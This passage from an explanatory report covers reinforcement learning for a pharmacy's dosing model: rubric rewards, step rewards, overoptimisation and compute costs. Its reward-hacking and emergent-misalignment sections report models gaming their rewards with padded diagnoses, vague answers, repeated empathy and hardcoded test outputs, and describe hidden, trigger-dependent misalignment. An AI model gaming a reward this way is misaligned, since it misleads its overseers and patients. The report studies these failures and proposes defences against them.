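| RL, rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Both the rubrics and the expert knowledge in the reference answers helped. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the HealthBench score by 7.8 points, and turning reference answers into rubrics added another 4.2. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the rubric-trained models had been trained on the same kind of grading. In a separate experiment on science questions, rubric training also beat the plain 1-to-10 judge on a multiple-choice exam, which doesn't use rubrics, by up to 7 percent in relative terms.

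Removing the rubric's importance labels did not lower the score, and neither did removing its criteria about common mistakes. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2 to 34.9 percent. Using the same general criteria for every question also worked poorly, because they missed what each question required. Writing a rubric for each question could be a lot of work for the pharmacists, but a model can draft the rubrics from their reference answers. Rubrics also helped small judge models more than large ones, which is useful for a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company and has to run its own judge.

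Judge models cost more to run than most verifiers. A rubric in the medical training set has 7.5 criteria on average, so marking each one separately for 16 answers takes about 120 judgements per question. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that feedback from a model like GPT-4o costs less than a cent per prompt. At that price, 120 judgements could cost up to about a dollar each time training returns to the question. Asking for one overall mark per answer takes only 16 judgements.

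Lambert also describes human preference data as noisy but fairly unbiased, and data from models as consistent but biased. A model judge that favours long answers does so consistently, so averaging more of its scores won't remove the bias. Rubrics suit medicine, law and other fields where experts can say what a good answer should contain, even if no single answer is correct.

### Combining a verifier with a judge

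Many questions have one part that a program can check and another that needs judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. How a developer combines the scores matters. In the security-policy example in OpenAI's guide, the reward is half the mark for the verdict plus half the mark for the explanation. GPT-4o marks the explanation, using a prompt that contains the company's policy, a reference explanation and several marked examples.

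One question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct verdict is "needs review".

| Verdict | Explanation | Label mark | Explanation mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "needs review" | The policy covers stored data only | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| "needs review" | Invented details of the policy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "yes" | The policy covers stored data only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
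| "yes" | The company encrypts data in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The answer in the third row contradicts itself, but its explanation can earn full marks because the judge's prompt includes the explanation without the verdict. The 0.5 in the last row comes from the guide's examples, where it is the mark for an answer that assumes encryption without confirmation. An answer with the wrong verdict can earn up to half the reward if the judge rates its explanation highly.

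This matters most when every answer in a group has the wrong verdict. Suppose four such answers earn 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.25, and GRPO gives the best-explained answer an advantage of +1.4. Training then makes that answer more likely, including its wrong verdict.

Multiplying the two marks would give every wrong verdict a reward of zero, much as ether0's training gave no reward for the wrong format. But a group with only wrong verdicts would then provide no signal. For a drug dose, that is probably acceptable, and the pharmacy could use SFT first to make correct doses more common. Adding the marks makes more sense when each part is useful by itself.

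### Rewards for steps

The rewards described so far apply to a finished answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish these from token-level rewards and from step-level rewards, which are given at the end of each step. Step-level rewards are attractive for long tasks because a single score at the end doesn't show which steps helped.

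*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulated consultations. The simulator stores how ill the patient is, but the model starts without the important findings. At each turn, the model outputs either a question about one finding or a final action. The outcome-only reward is the value of the action minus 0.03 for each question, so an action with a value of 0.90 after three questions earns 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81.

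The dense version adds credit for useful questions. After each answer, the simulator updates the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions and calculates their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model earns credit in proportion to the fall in entropy:

training reward = value of action − 0.03 × questions + λ × total fall in entropy

Repeating a question earns nothing, because the answer removes no uncertainty. The study sums the credit over each dialogue, so GRPO still gives every token in it the same advantage. The final test is the same for both versions and excludes the extra credit.

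On a task about chest and abdominal pain, the average test score over three training runs per method rose from 0.251 before training to 0.285 with outcome-only rewards and 0.313 with dense rewards, although the ranges for the two methods overlapped. The difference was clearer for moderately ill patients. At least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score in 38 percent of these cases with outcome-only rewards and in 67 percent with dense rewards. After training with either method, the model asked fewer questions than before, about two per case, while the ideal strategy requires nearly four. The test included only two high-risk patients, too few to show which method is safer for them.

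The size of the credit affects how many questions the trained model asks. In a second task, on anticoagulant dosing, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33, and each question carries a penalty of 0.03. With λ = 0.03, a useful question earns only 0.01 in credit, less than the penalty, and the model asked 1.2 questions on average. With λ = 0.1, the credit just offsets the penalty, and the model asked 2.7, close to the ideal. With λ = 0.2, the credit is twice the penalty, and the model asked 4.1. The best-calibrated setting, λ = 0.1, did not produce the best test score, because asking questions could improve the outcome only slightly in this task.

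Dense rewards did not always help. On a task about repeat prescriptions, the model had already learned a careful procedure through SFT. RL with either reward raised the average score by making the model ask fewer questions, but the score for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to about 0.04.

Calculating credit is easy here because the simulator contains every probability. A real hospital has no such simulator, so experts would have to label individual steps or a model would have to estimate their value. Step-level rewards are therefore most practical when a program can check the intermediate results. A dosing calculation is a good candidate, since the pharmacy could check the estimate of kidney function separately from the final dose.

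### Testing a reward before training

The pharmacy can find many problems with a reward before it pays for any training. It should first have pharmacists mark a set of answers that weren't used to design the reward, then compare their marks with the automatic ones. If the two agree on 90 of 100 answers, the true agreement rate is probably between about 84 and 96 percent. An overall figure can also hide failures on the rarest criteria. In Geng and colleagues' benchmark, only 230 of 5,505 comparisons concern safety, so a reward model could get all of them wrong and still be right almost 96 percent of the time.

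Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, followed a similar procedure at the investment company Vanguard. They wanted to train a model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. Before training, the team checked that the judge's scores matched the experts' grades and ranked good rewrites above poor ones. This check used the same rewrites that the rubric was based on, so it was an easier test than one with new examples.

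The spread of scores within a group also needs checking, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question. Bansal and colleagues generated eight rewrites of each question with the untrained model and scored them in several ways. A simple reward for finding the answer produced different scores in only 6.5 percent of groups. A graded measure of search quality raised this to 41 percent, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44 percent. Under the simple reward, every rewrite failed in only about 18 percent of groups, so in most of the groups with identical scores every rewrite presumably succeeded, and the reward was too easy to separate them.

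More spread did not guarantee better results. After training with the graded measure alone, the system found an answer in the top three passages for 71.9 percent of questions, the same as with no rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0 percent, even though it barely changed the spread. These were general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones, so the benefit for Vanguard's own documents is still unknown.

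Scores within a group can also differ because a judge's marks vary at random. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if seven answers score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the one at 0.71 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. Scoring the same answer several times will show whether a difference of 0.01 is larger than the judge's random variation. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains medical models with rubrics, takes a similar precaution when all eight answers in a group have the same score. A judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two verdicts agree.

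Finally, the pharmacy can check whether the model ever earns a high reward before RL. Murphy and Saenz did this by sampling 12 attempts per case. When they removed every high-risk example from the SFT data, the model never chose emergency treatment, so RL had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30 percent of those examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21 percent of attempts and passed the check, but RL still did not reliably correct its weakness on high-risk patients.

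## What goes wrong when the reward measures the wrong thing?

A reward can pass every check before training and still fail during it, because training changes the answers being scored. The pharmacy's judge model may grade the original model's answers accurately, then receive a style of answer that nobody tested it on. Researchers call the gap between what a reward measures and what the domain needs reward misspecification. Reward hacking is when the model earns more reward by exploiting that gap instead of giving better answers. The model doesn't have to plan this, because RL makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for the score.

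### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those choices. They then used PPO to train a language model to score well on a proxy, and used the large reward model's score as the measure of true quality. The proxy's score kept rising during training, but the large model's score rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

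They found that a simple formula fits the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original model. Then

true quality = d × (α − β log d)

where quality starts at zero, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means more gain from moving away from the original model, and a larger β means that the gain wears off sooner. The formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

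To find the peak, take the slope, which is α − β log d − β, and set it to zero. This gives log d = α/β − 1, so quality is highest at

d = exp( α/β − 1 )

and its value there is β × d. Quality is back to where it started when log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are invented values for illustration.

| KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
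|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The curve is quite flat near the top, so stopping at a KL divergence of 4 instead of 7.4 loses only 4 percent of the best possible gain, while training for much too long loses all of it. If the pharmacy isn't sure where the peak is, it should stop early.

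A better reward model raises the peak and moves it to a higher KL divergence. In the RL experiments, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the best gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the model can reach a KL divergence of 20 before quality declines. The size of the policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

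Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the shape of the curve. One is noise in the proxy's scores. If the proxy's errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. This makes the gain smaller than the reward suggests, but can't by itself turn it into a loss. The other is that training produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this second effect causes most of the decline.

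Later work supports the rise and fall in quality more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern, with quality judged by GPT-4, in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting the objective for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

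The 2022 experiments did not give a clear rule for how much preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Write M for the number of comparisons, K for the KL divergence from the original model, and σ for the spread of quality among answers. Leaving out a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, the largest possible gain is roughly

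σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and log M )

Moving the policy further than log M brings no benefit, and extra data helps progressively less. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the ceiling by only about 15 percent.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true quality. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99 percent of the variation in the best achievable quality, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well as its square root, so the results support steeply diminishing returns but don't establish the exact curve. They improved answers by picking the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 samples, or by reweighting the samples, rather than by running RL. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence for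 the same improvement, so the pharmacy shouldn't use log M directly as the limit for an RL run.

### Why narrow domains are riskier

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used broad collections of prompts. A specialised domain has less data, and often a weaker scorer.

Experts' time limits how many comparisons can be collected to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If a pharmacist needs two minutes for each comparison, making 2,000 comparisons takes about 67 hours. Fewer people can also notice when training goes wrong, because only a specialist will see that a model has started to recommend a slightly wrong dosing interval for a rare antifungal, whereas almost anyone can see that a chatbot has become long-winded.

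Small prompt sets add to the risk, because a trick that raises the reward on a few unusual cases can shape the model's overall behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 959 cases to train a model to diagnose disease from pathology reports.

The judge may also have too little knowledge of the subject. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients and reach a diagnosis. The judge that supplied the rewards was another copy of the same base model, Qwen3-8B. On 40 cases, the rank correlation between its scores and those of two licensed physicians was about 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is weak, although the paper describes it as moderately high. The physicians also gave the medical model Baichuan-M2 the highest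 average score of the four models tested, while the judge placed it third.

Finally, in some domains a vague answer can be a safe way to earn reward, because its terms are loose enough to match many reference answers. A judge might accept "a kidney problem" when the reference answer names a particular kidney disease, or "reduce the dose" when the pharmacist needs to know by how much. A verifier for arithmetic, by contrast, will not accept "a number below 100" in place of 62.

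### Exploits in medicine and computing

The *Doctor-R1* judge scored every turn of a consultation from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy. The reward was a weighted average of these scores. Early in training, the model began to repeat empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but told the patient very little. Lai and colleagues responded by adjusting the weights and adding vetoes for unsafe, inaccurate or badly reasoned answers.

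The final weights limit the reward for this trick but don't remove it. Empathy and humility each have a weight of 0.5 out of a total of 6.2, and safety has 1.0. A reply with top marks for all three and zero for everything else would score 0.32 out of a maximum of 1. No veto would block it, because vetoes apply only to negative scores. It would score lower than a useful reply, but if the other seven answers in a group are worse, GRPO will still reinforce it.

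Hua and colleagues trained a model to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The reward was higher if the correct diagnosis came early and the list was short. The model began to add rare diseases to its list for every case, because one of them was occasionally right. Sometimes it also gave diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex. It also began to give broad categories instead of specific diseases, because the verifier, a larger language model, tended to accept a category that included the correct disease.

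The reward formula helps to explain the extra diseases. With the setting for a first consultation, a correct diagnosis at the top of a list of three earns 0.73. Adding a fourth disease lowers this only to 0.72. If the first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right, the reward is 0.017 instead of zero. This small reward can have a large effect because GRPO scales advantages by the spread of rewards within the group. If the other seven answers earn zero and nothing else in the reward differs, the lucky guess gets as large an advantage as a perfect answer would.

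Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 and two checks that trigger it. One looks for contradictions with the known diagnosis or with basic medical facts. The other treats a diagnosis as too vague if it matches most of the diseases that the original doctors considered and ruled out. For example, "malignant tumour" might match the correct lymphoma, but it would also match a carcinoma and a melanoma that the doctors had rejected. The second check works only for the 384 of 959 training cases that came with a list of rejected diseases.

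Rewarding individual reasoning steps can also go wrong, depending on how the step scores are combined. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, using a second model to estimate the probability that each reasoning step was correct. When the reward was the average of the step scores, it climbed almost to its maximum of 1.0, but the model's accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below where it had started. When the reward was the lowest step score, it levelled off at about 0.74 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

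Averaging the step scores fails because easy steps can hide a bad one. Suppose a dosing answer has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with the 0.2 given for a mistake in the kidney function estimate. The average is 0.67. If the model adds six obvious statements that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.86 even though the mistake remains. The lowest score stays at 0.2 until the model corrects the estimate.

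A developer without an answer key might treat the model's most common answer to each question as correct and reward agreement with it. Fan and colleagues found that this can go wrong when there are few possible answers. They trained one model on open-ended mathematics problems and another on the same problems rewritten with four options each. The first model's accuracy rose steadily, while the second's rose at first and then collapsed.

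The difference arises when the most common answer is wrong. Mistaken attempts at an open-ended problem tend to produce many different numbers, so few of them match the most common one and earn a reward. With four options, many mistaken attempts choose the same letter, so they earn a reward and the mistake is reinforced. A pharmacy that limited answers to "keep the dose", "reduce it" or "stop the drug" would have the same problem.

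A verifier that runs ordinary code can also be exploited. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,877 tasks in which a model has to find the fault in a failed GPU training run. A program marks each answer without a judge model. In an early version, information attached to the prompts gave the answers away, and a simple keyword rule got a perfect score of 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg removed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296. GPT-4.1-mini, which had to work out the faults, scored 0.676.

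Sagtani and Garg found the leak by testing the benchmark, and they repaired the faulty reward before a model could learn to exploit it. If they had trained on the early version, RL could have taught the model to look for keywords, and its score would have looked like expertise in GPU faults.

A model rewarded for writing code can take a similar shortcut. If the only check is a set of unit tests, its program can pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. If the reward also depends on speed, as it might for a GPU kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on the processor), the code could return a saved result instead of doing the calculation. Changing the inputs on every run removes both shortcuts.

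### Do narrow errors spread?

The damage described so far stays within the task. A model that pads its diagnoses is worse at diagnosis, but nothing suggests that it is worse at anything else. Since 2025, researchers have been studying a more worrying possibility called emergent misalignment, in which a model learns bad behaviour in one narrow area and then behaves badly in unrelated ones.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI by training models to give wrong advice in single subjects. They used both SFT on examples of such advice and RL that rewarded it. Both methods produced misalignment. After RL, the models' written reasoning also changed, and in some of it the model took on what the researchers called a "bad boy" persona.

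This suggests a reason a narrow error might spread. Many changes to the weights would make a model give bad medical advice. One would teach it false medical facts, which would affect only medicine. Another would make it more inclined to act as a careless or malicious character, which would affect every subject.

For the pharmacy, the main limit of these experiments is that the researchers rewarded wrong advice on purpose. A faulty reward in a real project would usually favour correct answers and only occasionally favour wrong ones. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) comes closer to that situation. It reports misalignment that grew out of reward hacking in the kind of training that companies use for the models they release. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found that models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks also misbehaved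 elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reward hacking generalises widely and that developers should stop treating it as a series of isolated bugs.

The pharmacy can't infer from any of this how likely its own project is to produce such a model. Learning to give vague answers because they sometimes earn a reward is much milder than learning to give harmful advice. The risk is probably highest where the exploit amounts to deception, for example if the model learns to invent citations because the judge never checks them.

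SFT on bad examples had the same effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so choosing SFT over RL doesn't avoid the problem. A pharmacy that fine-tunes on old answers should check them for errors first. Someone can read the whole SFT training set before training begins, but in RL the model produces its bad examples during training, so someone has to inspect its outputs to find them.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies for misalignment can hide it instead of removing it, so that it appears only when something in the prompt triggers it. A model could then pass a general safety test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. The pharmacy should therefore run its tests on unrelated subjects twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts formatted like its dosing questions.

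### How well the defences work

The easiest defence is to check before training whether bad answers can score well. Sagtani and Garg's keyword rule takes very little effort to write, and it exposed a fault that would have made every later result meaningless. The pharmacy could likewise score some deliberately useless answers, such as one that says "reduce the dose and monitor the patient" whatever the question, one that lists every possible side effect, and one that contains only sympathy. If any of them scores well, the reward needs work.

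Changing how the reward combines its parts also takes almost no effort. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, using the lowest step score instead of the average turned a loss of 0.9 points into a gain of 8.5, with the same model, questions and scorer. This is among the strongest evidence for any defence, because they measured accuracy against known answers that played no part in the reward. But the result comes from one dataset, and the lowest score is only as reliable as the model that scores the steps.

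A veto applies the same idea to a whole answer. In one failure that Lai and colleagues describe, the patient mentioned taking over-the-counter medicines, and the model continued without asking which ones. The judge gave the reply 4 out of 5 for medical accuracy and −2 for safety. The reply would have earned a reward of +0.33 under their published weights, because its good qualities outweighed the omission, but the veto set the reward to −1.

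The evidence that vetoes make the trained model safer is weaker. When Lai and colleagues removed the veto, the share of unsafe replies in 500 test cases rose from 0.8 to 1.8 percent. That is a rise from about four replies to nine, which could easily be chance. The evaluator that supplied the rewards also decided which replies were unsafe. On HealthBench's emergency cases, which a different model graded, the score fell from 54.4 to 52.7 without the veto. A veto is easy enough to add that it is still worth having, but it works only when the judge detects the problem.

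Penalties for particular exploits also take little extra work if a judge is already reading every answer. Hua and colleagues added their two checks to the verifier's existing prompt. But someone has to discover an exploit before writing a penalty for it, and the model may then find another. Any project that trains with a judge should test with a different one, to avoid being misled by the first. Hua and colleagues tested their finished model with three stronger judge models from other sources, and a human expert marked 50 of the cases.

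Limiting the KL divergence is a more general defence because it doesn't depend on knowing the exploit, but the evidence for the usual KL penalty is disappointing. Gao and colleagues found that true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, with or without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At the same distance, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score with no measurable gain in true quality. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Fan and colleagues also used a small KL penalty, and it did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

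Early stopping works only if the pharmacy can tell when quality has peaked, and the reward can't show this because it keeps rising. Pharmacists would have to mark answers from several stages of training, which comes to 1,000 answers if they mark 100 at each of ten stages. A sample of 100 is too small to reveal a small decline. If the true accuracy is 70 percent, the measured figure will often be 5 points too high or too low. But quality changes little near its peak, so missing a small decline does little harm, and 100 answers are enough to catch a collapse.

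To address the cause of the decline, the developer can pause training, collect new expert comparisons of the current model's answers, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final quality. With the invented values used earlier, a single run of distance 4 gains 1.23, while two runs of distance 2 gain 2.61 in total.

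This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. Each round also needs fresh comparisons, which makes this one of the most expensive defences. It may still be a better use of experts' time than collecting every comparison at the start. Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns for comparisons of the original model's answers, but left data collected during training for future work. If the pharmacy can afford 4,000 comparisons, it could reasonably collect half before training and keep the other half for the answers the model gives later.

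The last defence is for experts to read the highest-scoring answers, because exploits that raise the reward will collect there. Lai and colleagues read about 50 high-scoring consultations a day during training, which is how they caught the repeated empathy. If 5 percent of the high-scoring answers contain an exploit, a sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent do, the chance is 39 percent on the first day and 78 percent after three days. At three minutes per answer, the reading would take a pharmacist two and a half hours a day. Readers can also recognise exploits that no one has thought to penalise, provided they are visible in the text, but they will miss a plausible but wrong dose in a fluent answer if they don't check the number.

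## How much more computation does reinforcement learning use than supervised fine-tuning?

RL uses more computation than SFT because the model must generate its own answers, and other models may have to process them, before training can adjust any weights. With answers of ordinary length, RL takes about 16 times as many arithmetic operations per question as SFT. The ratio can exceed 100 when the model reasons at length, but it can also fall to three or four. Training time and cost are only loosely related to the number of operations.

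### Counting the operations

A language model reads or writes a token in a forward pass, which uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Thinking Machines' 2025 study *LoRA Without Regret* breaks the backward pass into two calculations, each as large as the forward pass. One carries the error back through a layer, and the other finds the gradient for that layer's weights. A training step therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

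Suppose the pharmacy's model has 8 billion weights and a pharmacist's demonstration is 1,000 tokens long. Training the model once on that demonstration takes 6 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 4.8 × 10¹³ operations.

For RL, suppose the model being trained generates eight 1,000-token answers to the same question. A reward model of the same size scores the answers, and the original model also has to process each one because the developers use a KL penalty.

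| Part of the RL step | Operations per token | Operations for eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the answers | 2N | 1.28 × 10¹⁴ |
| Reading them with the original model | 2N | 1.28 × 10¹⁴ |
| Scoring them with the reward model | 2N | 1.28 × 10¹⁴ |
| Updating the policy | 6N | 3.84 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total | 12N | 7.68 × 10¹⁴ |

In total, reinforcement learning takes 16 times as much computation as training on the demonstration, because it uses eight answers instead of one and each token takes twice as many operations.

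This count ignores the tokens in the question and the computation for attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones and grows with the square of the length. Attention adds little computation when answers are short. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. In *RSIMed*, they estimate that attention made up less than 2 percent of the operations at the lengths in their run. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N is the number of weights used per token.

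### What changes the ratio

For one pass over the training questions, the ratio is

RL ÷ SFT = answers per question × (rollout length ÷ demonstration length) × (operations per rollout token ÷ 6N)

| Set-up | RL ÷ SFT |
|---|---|
| Eight 1,000-token answers, original model and reward model | 16 |
| The same, but with 8,000-token answers | 128 |
| 8,000-token answers and 8,000-token demonstrations | 16 |
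| 1,000-token answers, small verifier instead of a reward model | 13 |
| Small verifier and no KL penalty | 11 |
| Small verifier, no KL penalty, one pass of RL against three of SFT | 3.6 |

Response length has the largest effect. RL takes eight times as much computation when the model reasons for 8,000 tokens before giving a dose as when it answers in 1,000. This raises the ratio of RL to SFT computation from 16 to 128 if the SFT demonstrations stay short. If a teacher model writes demonstrations with equally long reasoning, SFT also takes eight times as much computation, and the ratio returns to 16.

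Replacing the reward model with a small verifier removes 2N operations per token, and dropping the KL penalty removes another 2N. Total computation also depends on the number of passes. Developers often go through a set of demonstrations several times, and an RL run may also need several passes, so the pharmacy should compare whole training plans rather than single steps.

Writing training questions and judging answers can add to the computation. Dai and colleagues used one copy of the original model to write new questions from medical literature and another to judge the answers. They allowed 10,000 tokens for each accepted question and 1,600 for judging each answer, which together made up about a quarter of the estimated computation. Their update also included an extra forward pass to calculate the probability of each token, which raised the update's computation from 6N to 8N.

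### Why the time differs from the count

A GPU can process all the tokens of a demonstration together, because the text already exists. But the model writes its own answers one token at a time, and for every new token the GPU must read the weights from memory again. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies reading the weights and the stored results for earlier tokens as the main limit on generation speed.

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. A GPU that reads 3 terabytes a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, needs about 5 milliseconds to read the model once. It does this once per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 5 seconds. The same chip at full speed could do the arithmetic for that answer in less than 0.02 seconds. Developers recover much of the lost time by generating many answers at once, since one reading of the weights can be used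 for all of them, but generation usually stays less efficient than training.

Sampling accounts for a sixth of the operations in the count above, but a much larger share of the time. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, using question and answer lengths from a commercial service. Sampling took 49 percent of the time in an average step, and 58 percent when they lengthened the answers to imitate long reasoning. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports 64 to 82 percent, rising with the maximum answer length.

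Part of the extra GPU time is spent waiting, because in the simplest kind of RL, training can't begin until the last answer in the batch is complete. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model completed half its answers within 13 seconds and 99 percent within 30 seconds, but took about 88 seconds to complete the last. Two-thirds of the generation time therefore went to the last 1 percent of answers. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a more extreme case with 256 answers spread over 16 GPUs. The last eight or fewer, each more than 40,000 tokens long, took between 30 and 80 percent of the generation time, while most of the GPUs sat idle.

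Raising the limit on answer length can therefore increase training time by a larger proportion than it increases the number of tokens. In a 14-billion-parameter run on competition mathematics, *TAILROLL* (2026) measured about 16 minutes per training step with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 52 minutes with a limit of 16,000. Its scheduling method cut the 52-minute step by 22 percent. Developers can also start the next batch, or the update, while the model is still generating the last answers, but some answers then come from an older version of the policy, which can affect accuracy.

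RL also needs more memory. In a common set-up, full training stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. That comes to 128 gigabytes for the pharmacy's model, not counting working space. RL may add a separate copy for fast generation, the original model for the KL penalty and a reward model, at 16 gigabytes each. PPO also trains a value function, which could need another 128 gigabytes.

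LoRA reduces most of this. It needs gradients only for the small added matrices, and switching those matrices off restores the original model, so the KL penalty doesn't require a second copy. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports fitting a GRPO run on one GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, using LoRA and storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each, though the 120-billion-parameter judge ran on another company's servers.

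An outside judge can become the slowest part of the system. If it takes 5 seconds to mark an answer and accepts 50 at a time, a batch of 512 answers takes nearly a minute, and the pharmacy's GPUs may be idle while they wait. Even a verifier can take noticeable time. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks, and a program checked whether each plan reached its goal. Three passes of SFT took about 54 hours on one GPU. They report that a single pass of RL took roughly five times as long on two GPUs. If that means five times as long as one pass of SFT, RL used about ten times as many GPU-hours per pass. With only three rollouts per problem, we would expect four or five times as many from the operation count. The researchers attribute RL's extra time to repeated sampling, decoding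 and checking.

RL reached its best result in fewer passes than SFT. After one pass of SFT, half a pass of RL brought the share of valid plans to 80 percent, close to the 83 percent that SFT reached after three passes. But the total time was no shorter, because each pass of RL was much slower.

### How much a rollout can teach

RL also gets less information from each answer. Thinking Machines point out that only the advantage term in the policy gradient contains information about the reward, because everything else depends only on the model and the text it has just written.

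A pass-or-fail reward answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is predictable. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

bits per rollout = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit per rollout at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.81 bits at 25 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent. Eight rollouts at a success rate of 1 percent therefore provide at most about 0.65 bits in total, however long the answers are. A more detailed score can carry more, up to about 3.5 bits per rollout for a rubric with 11 possible totals.

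A demonstration gives the model something to learn from at every token. Thinking Machines put the usual loss on training text at around one bit per token, so a 1,000-token demonstration might provide 1,000 bits. Eight pass-or-fail rollouts provide at most 8 bits and take 16 times as many operations. By these figures, SFT provides about 2,000 times as much information per operation.

That comparison overstates SFT's advantage. Most of the 1,000 bits describe the pharmacist's wording, such as whether the answer opens with "Thanks for checking", and very few of them matter to the pharmacy, whereas the single bit from a rollout records whether the dose was right. Both figures are also upper limits, and the calculation for RL applies only to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO and PPO. Still, the comparison helps explain why RL takes so much computation to teach a model something it rarely gets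 right.

### Why small adapters are enough for RL

If RL provides so little information, the model shouldn't need many weights to store what it learns. The size of a LoRA adapter depends on its rank, which is the width of the narrow matrices that training adds. At rank 1, each matrix is a single row or column of numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million weights, compared with 8 billion in the model.

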